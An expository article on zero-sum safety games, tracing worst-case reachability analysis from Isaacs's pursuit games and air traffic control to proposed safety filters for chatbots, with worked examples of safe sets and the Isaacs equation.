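# Zero-sum safety games: guaranteeing an AI system's safety against worst-case human behaviour

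## Why pose safety as a game against a worst-case human

A zero-sum safety game is a mathematical model for working out whether an automated system can keep people from harm whatever those people do. One player is the system, which may be an autopilot, a robot, a self-driving car or a chatbot. The other is an imagined opponent who stands in for the human and always makes the most damaging choice that the designers' assumptions allow. If the system can prevent harm when facing this opponent, it can prevent harm with any real person who stays within the same assumptions. The mathematics goes back to studies of pursuit in the 1950s, and control engineers have used it for aircraft and vehicles since the 1990s. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, proposed extending it to AI systems in general.

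### Actions now, harm later

A car travelling fast on a highway comes up behind stopped traffic. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but as Bajcsy and Fisac point out, it can make a collision a few moments later unavoidable, however hard the car then brakes.

A made-up example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, and is 80 metres from the back of a stationary queue. Full braking takes 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres, so the car can stop with 5 metres to spare. If it instead accelerates for one second at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 31 metres. It is then 49 metres from the queue at 32 metres per second, and needs about 85 metres to stop. Leaving steering aside, a crash is now certain, although the car hasn't hit anything yet. Holding a steady speed for that second would also make a crash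 certain, because the car would have 50 metres left and need 75 to stop.

A check that looked only at the immediate effect of each action would have passed both of those choices. Safety therefore depends on whole sequences of actions and on whether harm is still avoidable. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of safety methods for robots, counts a drone as already unsafe if it is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it, even though it has not yet hit anything.

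In standard terminology, the *state* is the set of facts that is enough to describe the situation and predict how it will develop. For the car, these are its speed and its distance from the queue. An *action* is anything a player can choose to do at each step, such as pressing the brake or, for a chatbot, producing a sentence. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation the player can distinguish, such as "Brake fully once the gap is within 5 metres of the stopping distance."

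When the car approaches a stationary queue, its policy and the laws of motion determine what happens. If the vehicle ahead is moving and has a human driver, the outcome also depends on that driver's choices, which the engineer doesn't control. The interaction is then a *dynamic game*, a game of many steps in which each player's actions change the state that both face next. A game is *zero-sum* when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Here the score could be the smallest gap that ever occurs between the two vehicles, which the following car tries to maximize and the imagined driver in front tries to minimize.

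A plan based on a prediction of what the driver in front will do covers only one future, or a handful, and the driver may do something else. The game covers every behaviour in a given set. For each policy the car might follow, the engineer finds the lead driver's behaviour that brings the gap lowest, and then picks the policy for which this lowest gap is largest. If that gap is above zero, every other behaviour in the set leaves at least as much room. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025), a study of one robot interacting with one person, relies on this inference. Its robot plans against the worst human actions within bounds that the designer sets, so that safety there carries over to the human's other responses.

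The inference requires bounds on how hard the lead vehicle can brake, but no data on how often drivers brake hard. If the engineer allows for a lead vehicle that stops instantly, the following car must always keep its full stopping distance. If the lead vehicle can brake only as hard as real brakes permit, a much shorter gap is enough.

### Safe on average, or safe for every behaviour in a stated set

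Most claims about safety are statistical: so many accidents per million miles, or so many harmful answers per thousand conversations. Hsu and colleagues set the two kinds of claim side by side. Write xₖ for the state at step k, F for the *failure set* (the states that count as harm), and dₖ for whatever the system does not control at that step, such as the other driver's action. A robust guarantee requires that

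xₖ is never in F, for every k ≥ 0 and every sequence d₀, d₁, d₂, … drawn from a stated set D.

A probabilistic guarantee starts from an assumed distribution over the dₖ and requires that

P(xₖ is never in F, for every k ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is a failure rate that the designer is willing to accept. As long as δ is above zero, harm can occur even when every assumption behind the guarantee is true.

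Suppose a car follows too closely, so that it always hits a driver who brakes hard but never one who brakes gently. If one in every thousand drivers it meets brakes hard and the rest brake gently, the car meets a 99.9% standard but fails the robust one. Extreme events tend to be rare, so a system can fail systematically in certain unlikely conditions and still count as statistically safe. Hsu and colleagues connect this problem to the regulatory investigations of some automated driving systems.

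Hu (2025), in *From Gambits to Assurances*, asks whether it is enough for an autonomous vehicle to avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time. Hu proposes complementing statistical methods with robust assurances under vetted operating conditions. When little is at stake, a small failure probability δ is sensible. The standard example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which may bump into things as long as it does so rarely enough.

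A robust guarantee means that a certain class of failure will not happen under certain conditions, which engineers call the *operational design domain*. For a self-driving car, these conditions may include the weather, the time of day and the type of road. In a safety game, they also include limits on what the other player can do. The guarantee does not apply outside these conditions. People sometimes object that a guarantee against every behaviour promises absolute safety, which no machine can deliver, but Hsu and colleagues call this a misreading.

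### From pursuit games to aircraft, cars and robots

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation in 1948, when it did mostly military research for the US Air Force. By his own account, quoted in MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, researchers there initially discussed one scheme after another for steering a missile towards an enemy aircraft, and each met the same objection, that the aircraft might do something else. Isaacs concluded that nobody could identify the best pursuit without also asking what the best evasion was.

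Isaacs's first report, *Games of Pursuit*, came out in 1951. In one of its games, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot, and the pedestrian can survive only by evading the car until rescue comes. Colleagues found the work "too hard" or "not rigorous", and a journal rejected it. Isaacs set out the theory more fully in four research memoranda in late 1954 and early 1955. According to Breitner (2005), in *The Genesis of Differential Games in Light of Isaacs' Contributions*, these formed the basis of his well-known 1965 book. The first, *Differential Games I*, introduced the ideas through games of pursuit, battle and aiming, and *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954) took up the mathematical definition. A differential game is a dynamic game in continuous time whose state changes according to differential equations.

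Isaacs felt that readers kept missing what was new about the games he studied. In a 1969 article, he stressed that most classical mathematics in effect deals with one player, whereas these games have two players with opposite goals, and each must plan for an opponent who is also planning for them.

Safety engineers adopted the theory of pursuit-evasion games to design for the evader. In their version, capture is an accident and the pursuer is whatever they cannot control. In the late 1990s, US aviation planners were considering Free Flight, a scheme in which pilots would choose their own routes, and somebody had to show that aircraft could still keep clear of one another. *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*, by Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry, posed this as a two-player zero-sum game. The first aircraft controls its own speed or turning. The second aircraft's speed or turning is uncertain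 within known limits, and the analysis treats it as a disturbance. The solution is the set of starting positions from which the first aircraft can keep a safe distance whatever the second one does. The pilot is free to save fuel or stay on route inside that set, and has to make a particular manoeuvre only at its edge.

Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, applied the same reasoning to automated highways, on which cars would travel in tight groups called platoons. Sensors on the platoon behind can measure its own speed, the gap, and the relative speed of the platoon in front, but the front platoon's future acceleration and braking are unknown. They therefore allowed any acceleration between fixed limits, subject to the speed limit and a ban on reversing, and looked for a way of driving that prevents a collision in every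 case. The paper also draws on work in computer science. In 1962 Alonzo Church, studying the design of digital circuits, asked how to build a controller that meets its specification whatever inputs arrive, and Büchi, Landweber and Rabin solved the problem over the following decade using a discrete version of the same kind of game.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, report a test on real air traffic. Their method treats one aircraft as the pursuer and another as the evader. It computes the *backward reachable set*, which contains all the states from which the pursuer can force a loss of separation, meaning that the two aircraft come within five nautical miles of each other. Simulation could not compute this set because it checks one trajectory at a time. They ran about 1,600 cases with data from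 the control centre that covers northern California and Nevada, treating each aircraft in turn as the pursuer. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

Three false alarms is a small drawback for planning against the worst case, but high-altitude flight suits the method. Three numbers describe the position and heading of one aircraft relative to another, and flight data supply realistic limits on speed and turning. The behaviour of pedestrians and drivers is harder to bound. Bajcsy and Fisac note that where good models of human behaviour are lacking, engineers have usually assumed very pessimistic limits, which have often made the machines too cautious. Researchers studying robots among people still use the game. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024), for instance, gives the robot a goal to reach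 as well as failures to avoid, and models the human as a "virtual adversary" who tries to prevent it from doing either.

### Chatbots, values and needs

Bajcsy and Fisac argue that a conversation can go wrong in the same way as the drive towards the traffic jam. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. The instruction is harmless in itself, but a few steps later the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe answer would have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start, much as a safe driver brakes before it is too late to stop. Developers usually make AI models safe by tuning their outputs to agree with human examples and feedback. Bajcsy and Fisac object that nobody can judge the consequences of an output without considering what the person does next. In 2024 their proposal was a research programme, and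 engineers had built run-time safeguards of this type only for physical machines, whose states are quantities such as position and speed.

They separate *values* from *needs* to define what the chatbot must protect. Values are what the system should optimise, such as a user's preferences or a reward that adds up over time. Needs are constraints that must hold at every moment, because violating one can cause unacceptable and often irreparable damage, such as bodily injury or financial ruin.

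Suppose a designer combines helpfulness and safety into one score, with plus 1 for a helpful answer and minus 1,000 for a serious injury. A helpful answer with a one in 2,000 chance of leading to injury then gains one point and loses half a point on average, so a system that maximises the score will give it. If avoiding injury is a constraint instead, the system cannot give that answer, however helpful it is, provided the designer has chosen to guard against the behaviour that leads to the injury.

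Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as "the continued satisfaction of the human's critical needs at all times". An interaction is safety-critical if it could develop in a way that violates such a need. They argue that an AI system is always uncertain about what a person believes and intends, and hence about what the person will do, so it should be able to maintain safety for any conceivable behaviour. The argument also depends on the requirement that critical needs be met at all times, because a designer could handle uncertainty alone with probabilities. If a constraint must always hold, no failure rate δ is acceptable, and the designer has to specify a set of human behaviours and guarantee safety against all of them.

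The adversary is a way to find weak points in a policy, and using one doesn't assume that people want to hurt themselves or others. The pilots in the air traffic data were not chasing anyone, and the child with the metal bowl is making an innocent mistake. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry described the environment's actions as "unknown and therefore possibly hostile", meaning that the engineer allows for hostility because they don't know what the environment will do. Bajcsy and Fisac describe their adversary as a worst-case model, not a statistically calibrated one, so it doesn't estimate how often anyone behaves that way. They think this benefits people whose behaviour departs from the dominant patterns in the training data. Including unlikely behaviours makes room for these people, whom a forecast of the typical user may leave out.

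## The parts of the game: what the AI knows, what the human may do, what counts as failure

A chatbot helping a child make popcorn can't see the bowl, and it doesn't know whether the child has used a microwave before or is reading its replies carefully. Bajcsy and Fisac describe such a conversation as a game by separating the facts of the situation from what the AI has found out about them.

### The world, the person and the information state

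The *world state*, s, contains the facts outside both players, such as the bowl being metal. The person's *internal state*, h, contains their beliefs and intentions. For example, the child may believe that any bowl will do. The AI has no direct access to s or h. It has only its *information state*, z, an internal summary of everything it has seen so far. For a chatbot, z can be an embedding of the conversation, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text.

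At each step the AI takes an action a, which could be a word, a sentence or an automated operation on a website. The human takes an action d, such as typing a message, giving a thumbs-down or buying something online. These actions change the world, and what the person sees and hears changes their beliefs. The AI's information state changes too, according to

z′ = f(z, a, d, o),

where z′ is the next information state and o is anything else the AI observes, such as a sensor reading or a web page. The function f is a *world model*. Once o is given, nothing in the update is left to chance. If the AI has no way of noticing part of d, f has to ignore that part. When the child silently switches on the microwave, z stays as it was until some later message or observation gives it away.

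In effect, z stands for the set of all world states and human internal states that fit what the AI has seen. Suppose the bowl could be metal, ceramic or plastic. If the chatbot asks whether it is metal and gets a truthful answer, the set shrinks. Asking a question is therefore a move in the game, and it is sometimes very useful.

Computer scientists use the same device for games in which a player sees only part of the state. *Controllers with Minimal Observation Power (Application to Timed Systems)* (2012) converts such a game into one with nothing hidden by treating each set of states that are still possible as a single state of a new game. The conversion assumes that the player can observe whether the safety condition holds. Without that assumption, the games are more complicated to solve, according to *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007).

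A neural network only approximates this ideal summary, and its memory is limited. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built safeguards for language-model agents in which z encodes a fixed number of recent observations and actions, such as those that fit in the model's context window. If a user mentioned a nut allergy before that window began, z no longer contains it.

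### What the human may do

Robot designers often guard against a fixed set D. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) gives the example of external forces up to a certain size.

Bajcsy and Fisac instead let the limits depend on the information state z, which determines a set D(z) of *allowable human actions*. A designer who wants to assume nothing can include every action a human could take. A less pessimistic designer can leave some out. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest reckless behaviour as a candidate, meaning a harmful action by someone who, judging by z, is aware of the consequences.

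This is why the set has to depend on z. Before any warning, heating a metal bowl is an innocent mistake, and D(z) should include it. Once the chatbot has explained the danger and the child has said they understand, a designer may decide to exclude it. A fixed set would have to include it both before and after the warning, or not at all.

One way to construct D(z) is to take every internal state h consistent with z, list the actions the designer assumes a person in that state could take, and combine the lists. If the AI can't tell whether the child knows that metal shouldn't go in a microwave, D(z) includes what a child who doesn't know might do.

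A real person acts on their own beliefs, h, but h is not available to the analysis. The imagined opponent, or *virtual adversary*, therefore has a policy that maps z, what the AI knows, to an action. This lets the adversary exploit everything the AI doesn't know. For example, it may act as if the bowl is metal whenever that is consistent with z.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the information state can be wrong. For example, the child might type "ok" without reading the warning, and the AI might take this as understanding. D(z) would then no longer include heating a metal bowl, so the guarantee would not apply if the child did it anyway. The analysis becomes less cautious as the AI learns about a person, so a mistake in what it has learned can remove protection where the person needs it.

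### True failure and inferred failure

Bajcsy and Fisac define the *true failure set*, F*, as all combinations of world state and human internal state that violate a critical need. Their examples include injury, financial ruin, social ostracism and psychological harm. Because the definition includes the person's internal state, the same circumstances can harm one person and not another.

The AI can't check membership of F* directly. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot that produces a racist remark may get no sign of its effect on the reader. The game therefore uses an *inferred failure set*, F, which contains every information state in which the AI assesses that a failure may have occurred. To meet the safety requirement, z must never enter F. This protects the person only to the extent that F captures F*.

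Taken literally, the word "may" in that definition puts z in F whenever any possibility that z leaves open counts as harm. This is a cautious rule. If z never excluded the truth, the AI would miss no harm, and all its errors would be false alarms. But a chatbot can hardly ever rule out that its user is distressed, so almost every conversation would count as a failure from its first line, and the AI would have no safe states to stay in. A workable F has to disregard some remote possibilities, which means the AI can miss real harm as well as raise false alarms.

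*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates both errors with a robot arm. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safeguard trained on infrared and ordinary colour images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one trained on colour images alone failed to lift it in 85% of trials. Colour images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for infrared. A simple classifier using the colour images was right 87% of the time, but only 63% when safe and unsafe cases counted equally.

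Kim and colleagues call this an *estimation gap*, meaning that the AI can't tell whether a failure is happening now. They distinguish it from a *prediction gap*, in which the AI can recognise a failure once it occurs but can't see it coming. To create a prediction gap, they had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. A spill is obvious on camera, but only when it is too late to prevent it. The camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that went on to cause one. A model that also had a touch sensor on the gripper made that mistake once.

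Making the system more cautious can reduce the spills caused by missing touch information, but it causes false alarms instead. The team adjusted each model's threshold so that it would let through about 12% of spills. To meet that target, the camera-only version had to stop the arm whenever it predicted at least a 2% chance of a spill. In new trials, both versions let through 14% of the pours from full bottles. With empty bottles, where pouring was harmless, the version with touch sensing allowed 60% of pours, while the camera-only version allowed only 18%.

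Better reasoning about the same z can't remove this trade-off entirely. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two situations produce the same z, and an action is safe in one but dangerous in the other. A safeguard that uses only z and the proposed action must make the same decision in both, so it is wrong in at least one. If it must always refuse the action when it is dangerous, it also has to refuse it when it is safe.

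Information can also be lost after the sensors have picked it up. In a simulated maze, a system steered a ball past a block that was visible in the camera images. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. A safeguard that used the internal representation of the system's planner told none of the pairs apart, because the planner had been trained to predict its own next state, which did not require it to keep information about the block. A separate network, trained only on labels of safe and unsafe outcomes, told 86% of the pairs apart. When both were tuned to miss about 2% of dangerous actions, the planner-based safeguard refused 30% of safe actions and the separate network refused 16%.

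The planner-based safeguard met its 2% target for the overall miss rate, but it accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The overall rate stayed low because most dangerous actions involved walls.

### Four ways to say what counts as failure

Someone has to decide what goes into the failure set. Bajcsy and Fisac sort the options by whether the need at stake belongs to everyone or to one person, and by whether anyone states it explicitly.

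*Factory rules* are explicit and apply to everyone. Society's representatives agree on certain universal needs, and designers build them in. An early example is Constitutional AI, a training method in which designers supply material that teaches a model to recognise harmful or illegal responses. People can inspect and debate these rules, but whoever writes them has to think of each hazard in advance. "Do not put metal in a microwave" is easy to write once someone has thought of it, but a kitchen has many such hazards. Rules also fit individuals badly. Pandya and colleagues list as a limitation that their safeguards work for one fixed specification and can't yet adapt to different people's needs.

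*Common sense* covers needs that everyone shares and nobody bothers to state, such as not being electrocuted. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest getting these by prompting a generative model. As anecdotal evidence, they gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a child, home alone, follows a chatbot's instructions for popcorn, and asked whether the user might have been harmed. Its answer was that the bowl might not be microwave-safe, that steam could build up under the plate covering it, and that four minutes might be too long. Prompting a model for possible harms will turn up some in almost any conversation about cooking, so someone still has to decide how much potential for harm counts as failure.

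With *direct feedback*, people state their own needs, such as avoiding a food that could cause a severe allergic reaction. They might correct the AI's output or label it as harmful. *AnySafe* (2025) applies a version of this to robots. The user supplies an image of what to avoid, and the system treats sufficiently similar situations as failures. A calibrated threshold sets how similar a situation must be, and therefore how large the failure set is. Direct feedback depends on people knowing their needs and mentioning them in time. Someone who labels an output as harmful after being hurt by it is too late to prevent the first injury, and a young child may not know about an allergy at all.

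*Need reading* means inferring a person's unstated needs from their behaviour. Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a future chatbot that detects signs that a topic distresses a user, perhaps because of a trauma they have never disclosed. This could help people who can't or won't say what they need, but behaviour is ambiguous evidence of what someone needs to avoid.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how the inference can go wrong. Suppose an AI watches a skilled driver cross a forest and tries to work out what the driver is avoiding. The driver never hits a tree and never enters a position from which hitting one is inevitable, such as heading for a tree too fast to stop or turn. A driver avoiding only the trees would therefore drive exactly like one who was also avoiding all of those positions, and the AI can't tell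 which it is watching, however much careful driving it sees. It learns the larger set, which contains every position from which failure can no longer be prevented.

That set depends on how well the vehicle can manoeuvre. For a nimble vehicle it is barely larger than the trees, while for a clumsy one it extends well beyond them. If an AI learns the set from the clumsy vehicle and applies it to the nimble one, it will keep the nimble vehicle out of places where it could drive safely. The game makes this worse, because the learned set becomes the failure set, and solving the game adds a further buffer of states from which that set is unavoidable. If the same happened with people, an AI that learned from a frail or anxious person could mistake the situations they avoid as a precaution for the harm itself.

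### From a specification to a safety margin

A failure set only divides states into failures and non-failures, but the game also needs a score for the players to compete over. This score is the *safety margin* ℓ(z), which is negative inside the failure set and elsewhere measures how far the state is from failure.

The safety margin is easy to calculate when it is measured in money. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that must keep a user's bank balance above their monthly cost of living. The margin is the balance minus the cost of living. Someone with $2,600 who needs $2,000 a month has a margin of $600, and a $700 purchase would reduce it to minus $100. In their own shopping experiment, Pandya and colleagues used the budget minus the cart total.

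If a vehicle is at distance q from the centre of a round obstacle of radius r, the margin is q − r. A vehicle 3.5 metres from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 1 metre has a margin of 2.5 metres. If there are several obstacles, the designer takes the smallest margin, since hitting any obstacle is a failure. Pandya and colleagues did this for simulated driving, and also counted the edges of the road.

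Taking the minimum also lets a designer combine different kinds of harm, but someone has to choose a common scale by deciding how many dollars are as close to failure as one metre. The scale affects which danger the AI responds to first when several are near, but not which states count as failures, because rescaling a number never changes its sign.

These margins depend on the actual state of the world, whereas ℓ is a function of the information state z. A cautious designer can set ℓ(z) to the lowest margin among the possibilities that z leaves open. If pending payments mean that the balance could be anywhere from $2,300 to $2,600, the margin is $300. Checking the account could raise it to $600 without any change in the balance.

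Psychological harm has no obvious unit, so the margin is usually the output of a classifier trained on examples that people have labelled as failures or not. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, note that people find it far easier to say whether something has gone wrong than to say how close it came. But when a classifier is trained on yes-or-no labels, its margin tends to stay high over most safe states and then drop abruptly at the boundary, so it gives little warning as the system approaches failure.

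Nakamura and colleagues smoothed the drop without collecting more labels by penalising steep changes between safe and failed examples during training. In a simulated driving task, this cut the largest step-to-step jump in the margin by 86%. They then had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets. With the abrupt margin, the safeguard prevented spills but let the arm complete only 38% of its lifts. With the smoother margin, it still prevented spills and let the arm complete 80%.

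Smoothing would probably help less with psychological harm. The method assumes that someone can identify a failure from the observations alone, which is reasonable when the failure is as visible as sweets lying on a table. But a distressed user may send the same cheerful message as a contented one, and the damage may appear weeks later. The labels are then unreliable, so even the sign of the margin is uncertain. Smoothing them would still produce a precise distance to the failure boundary, even though the boundary's location is unknown.

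### The safe set

Bajcsy and Fisac define the *safe set* as all the information states from which the AI can keep out of the failure set for good. A starting state z₀ belongs to it if

there exists an AI policy such that, for all allowable human policies, zₜ is never in F, for every t ≥ 0.

An allowable human policy always picks its action from D(z). The AI's policy can respond to everything the person has done so far, because z records it, but it can't depend on what the person will do. At the start of the popcorn conversation, z₀ is in the safe set if some way of conducting the conversation would protect every child the assumptions allow. The definition leaves out the observation o, which also affects z. A strict guarantee would have to hold for every possible observation.

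The order of "there exists" and "for all" in the definition matters. Suppose a delivery robot and a cyclist meet head-on on a narrow path. Neither can stop, so each must swerve east or west at the same instant, and they collide if they choose the same side. For every cyclist there exists a robot policy that avoids a crash, which is to go west if this cyclist goes east and east if this cyclist goes west. The situation would therefore count as safe if the definition were "for all human policies there exists an AI policy". But no single robot policy works for both a cyclist who goes east and one who goes west, so the situation does not count as safe under the actual definition. That is the right answer for a robot that doesn't know which cyclist it has met. The robot would be safe if it could pull off the path, or if it could see the cyclist swerve before choosing a side.

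Any state that passes the actual definition also passes the swapped one, since a policy that works against everybody works against each person. The reverse does not always hold, as the cyclist example shows, so swapping can add states to the set but not remove any. In the added states, the AI would have to know in advance whom it is dealing with. Control engineers also favour the more cautious order. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) recommends giving any advantage to the disturbance, which in discrete time means letting it move second, to keep the estimate of the safe set conservative.

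Pandya and colleagues leave out "for all allowable human policies". Their safe set requires only that some AI policy avoids failure, and they treat the person's responses as part of how the world behaves. When they tested an AI that advises a driver, another language model played the driver and responded to advice in a fixed way. Their method can find advice that works well for that driver, but it gives no guarantee for one who responds differently.

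## The safety value function: definition, a worked example and what the number means

Whether an information state belongs to the safe set is a yes-or-no question. The safety margin ℓ makes it possible to ask instead how much room the AI can be sure of keeping. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe this step as turning a "game of kind", such as not hitting an obstacle, into a "game of degree", such as staying as far from it as possible. The solution of the second game is the safety value function,

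V(z) = max over AI policies, min over human policies, min over t ≥ 0, of ℓ(zₜ), starting from z₀ = z.

The innermost minimum in the formula is the lowest margin in the series of states z₀, z₁, z₂, … that follows once both players' policies are fixed. The middle minimum picks the human policy, among those that always choose from D(z), that makes this lowest margin as small as possible. The outer maximum picks the AI policy with the best worst-case result. Since ℓ is negative only inside the failure set, the AI can stay out of that set forever exactly when V(z) is at least 0.

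Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works out V for a robot heading towards a wall. If the robot is at distance p, moves at speed v and can brake at up to ū, its best policy is to brake fully, so

V = p − v² / (2ū),

which is the distance now minus the braking distance. The same formula applies to the earlier car approaching a stationary queue. Its value is 80 − 75 = 5 metres at first, and about 49 − 85 = −36 metres after one second of acceleration. The margin ℓ, which is just the distance to the queue, is still 49 metres at that moment. (The queue doesn't move, so there is no opponent and the middle minimum has no effect.)

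V is never larger than ℓ, because the minimum in the formula includes the present state. Derajić treats the difference between them as the margin lost to the dynamics. For the car, this is the braking distance. In a game with a human, the difference also includes any margin that the worst allowable human behaviour can remove.

### Why the lowest margin and not a total

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns to act by trial and error, usually works with rewards that add up over time. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) point out that such rewards do not fit questions about whether a system ever enters a certain set of states, questions they call "fundamentally non-additive".

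Suppose one conversation has margins of 3, 3, −1, 3 and 3, and another has a margin of 1 at all five steps. The totals are 11 and 5, so a system that maximised the total would choose the first conversation, in which somebody gets hurt. The lowest margins are −1 and 1, so a system that maximised the minimum would choose the second, in which nobody does. Adding safe steps after the injury would raise the first conversation's total further but leave its minimum at −1.

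A designer who totals rewards over time can also get safety by making the penalty for failure large enough. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that, under mild assumptions, some penalty is always enough and any larger one also works. In one of its examples, the policy became safe everywhere only with a penalty of 111, about a hundred times the reward. It is hard to know how large the penalty must be, and one that is too small produces a policy that looks reasonable but still fails from some states. Taking the minimum over time instead of the total removes the need to choose a penalty.

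Taking the minimum discards a lot of information. An interaction that reaches −1 once gets the same score as one that stays there for an hour, and V doesn't measure whether the AI was useful to the person.

### The Isaacs equation

Computing V straight from the definition would mean playing every AI policy against every human policy. If a game has ten states and each player has ten actions in each, that is 10¹⁰ policies a side and 10²⁰ pairs. A shorter route comes from separating the first moment from all the later ones:

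min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(zₜ) = min{ ℓ(z₀), min over t ≥ 1 of ℓ(zₜ) }.

Neither player can do anything about ℓ(z₀), because the interaction is already at z₀. Their choices affect only the second term. In the first round the AI takes an action a, the human takes an action d from D(z), and the information state becomes z′. From then on they face the same game as two players who had started at z′, because z′ contains everything that determines what can happen next, including which human actions are allowable. The best the AI can guarantee from there is V(z′), by definition. Putting this in place of the second term gives the Isaacs equation:

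V(z) = max over AI actions a, min over allowable human actions d, of min{ ℓ(z), V(z′) }.

This equation is the two-player counterpart of the Bellman equation, the standard tool for problems in which one decision-maker acts over many steps. The derivation assumes that the two actions alone determine z′. Bajcsy and Fisac allow for uncertainty in what the AI will observe by averaging V(z′) over the possible observations.

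Because ℓ(z) is the same for every pair of actions, it can move to the front:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a, min over d, of V(z′) }.

This form is easier to calculate by hand. The value is the smaller of the current margin and the highest value the AI can guarantee after the next round.

### The microwave game

In this made-up game, a child asks a chatbot how to heat some food. The designer has chosen the margins on an arbitrary scale.

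| State | Situation | Margin ℓ | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | The child has asked | 3 | The AI chooses U, C or R |
| U | The AI has given vague advice | 2 | The child picks a glass bowl (H) or a metal one (X) |
| C | The AI has specified a microwave-safe bowl | 2 | The child picks a glass bowl (H) or asks again (C) |
| R | The AI has sent the child to an adult | 1 | Final |
| H | The food is hot and the child is unharmed | 3 | Final |
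| X | There is metal in the microwave | −1 | Final |

Only one player has a choice at each state. Nothing changes after a final state, so the lowest margin from then on is the current one: V(H) = 3, V(R) = 1 and V(X) = −1. We find the other values by working backwards from these.

At U the child chooses between H and X, and the adversary picks the worse of the two:

V(U) = min{ 2, min{3, −1} } = −1.

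At C, either the child picks the glass bowl sooner or later, or the child keeps asking for ever. The margin never drops below 2 in either case, so V(C) = 2. The AI then has three options at S, with values of −1, 2 and 1:

V(S) = min{ 3, max{−1, 2, 1} } = 2.

The optimal choice is therefore C, the specific instruction.

U is like the car that is already going too fast. Its margin is 2 and nobody has come to harm, but the AI can no longer prevent the child from using a metal bowl. Whether the AI can prevent this depends on the rules of the game as well as on the advice. If the AI could add a warning before the child acted, moving the game from U to C, V(U) would be 2.

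Now suppose that the designer is less trusting and also allows the child to ignore the instruction at C and use a metal bowl. The adversary will choose this, so V(C) falls to −1. At S,

V(S) = min{ 3, max{−1, −1, 1} } = 1,

and the AI should send the child to an adult. If there is no adult at home, R disappears and the value becomes

V(S) = min{ 3, max{−1, −1} } = −1.

The child's question and the margin of 3 are the same in all three versions, and only the later possibilities differ. In any such game, adding an allowable human action either lowers V or leaves it unchanged, and adding an AI action either raises V or leaves it unchanged.

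A child who keeps asking at C is safe but never eats. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter game for robots, in which a state has a value of at least 0 only if the robot can reach a target without failing on the way. If H and R were the targets in this example, C's value would be below 0 even in the first version, because the adversary could keep the child asking forever.

### Why the equation has many solutions

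The calculation of V(C) relied on the definition of V. The Isaacs equation alone would not have settled it. In the first version it gives

V(C) = min{ 2, min{V(H), V(C)} } = min{ 2, 3, V(C) } = min{ 2, V(C) }.

This is true if V(C) is 2, but also if it is 1, 0 or −100. Any number up to 2 fits, because C can lead back to itself and so V(C) appears on both sides of the equation. Treating the final states as loops creates the same problem, since the function that assigns −100 to every state then satisfies the equation everywhere. Several functions therefore solve the equation, but only one is the true value. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) describes a similar ambiguity in other problems without discounting, and its example also has a state that loops back to itself.

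The choice between them affects what the AI does. If C were worth −100, the best option at S would be R, and the AI would send every child to an adult even though the specific instruction was safe. If no adult were home, it would find no safe option.

The true value function V is the greatest solution of the equation. If a function W satisfies the equation and W(z) = w, then ℓ(z) is at least w, and the AI has an action that keeps W at or above w at the next state, whatever the human does. The same holds at every later state, so the AI can keep the margin at or above w forever, which means that V(z) is at least w. No solution therefore exceeds V anywhere, and V is itself a solution. The only mistake a wrong solution can make about whether a state is safe is to make a safe state look dangerous.

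Mathematicians call such a solution a *fixed point* because putting it into the right-hand side of the equation returns it unchanged. *Minkowski games* (2016) proves a matching result for a family of safety games, that the set of states from which the safe player can win is the greatest fixed point of an operation that removes states where the opponent can force a win. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) uses the same characterisation for a controller that sees only part of the state, and computes the largest set of memories from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely.

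To find the greatest solution, start from V₀ = ℓ and apply the right-hand side again and again:

Vₖ₊₁(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a, min over d, of Vₖ(z′) }.

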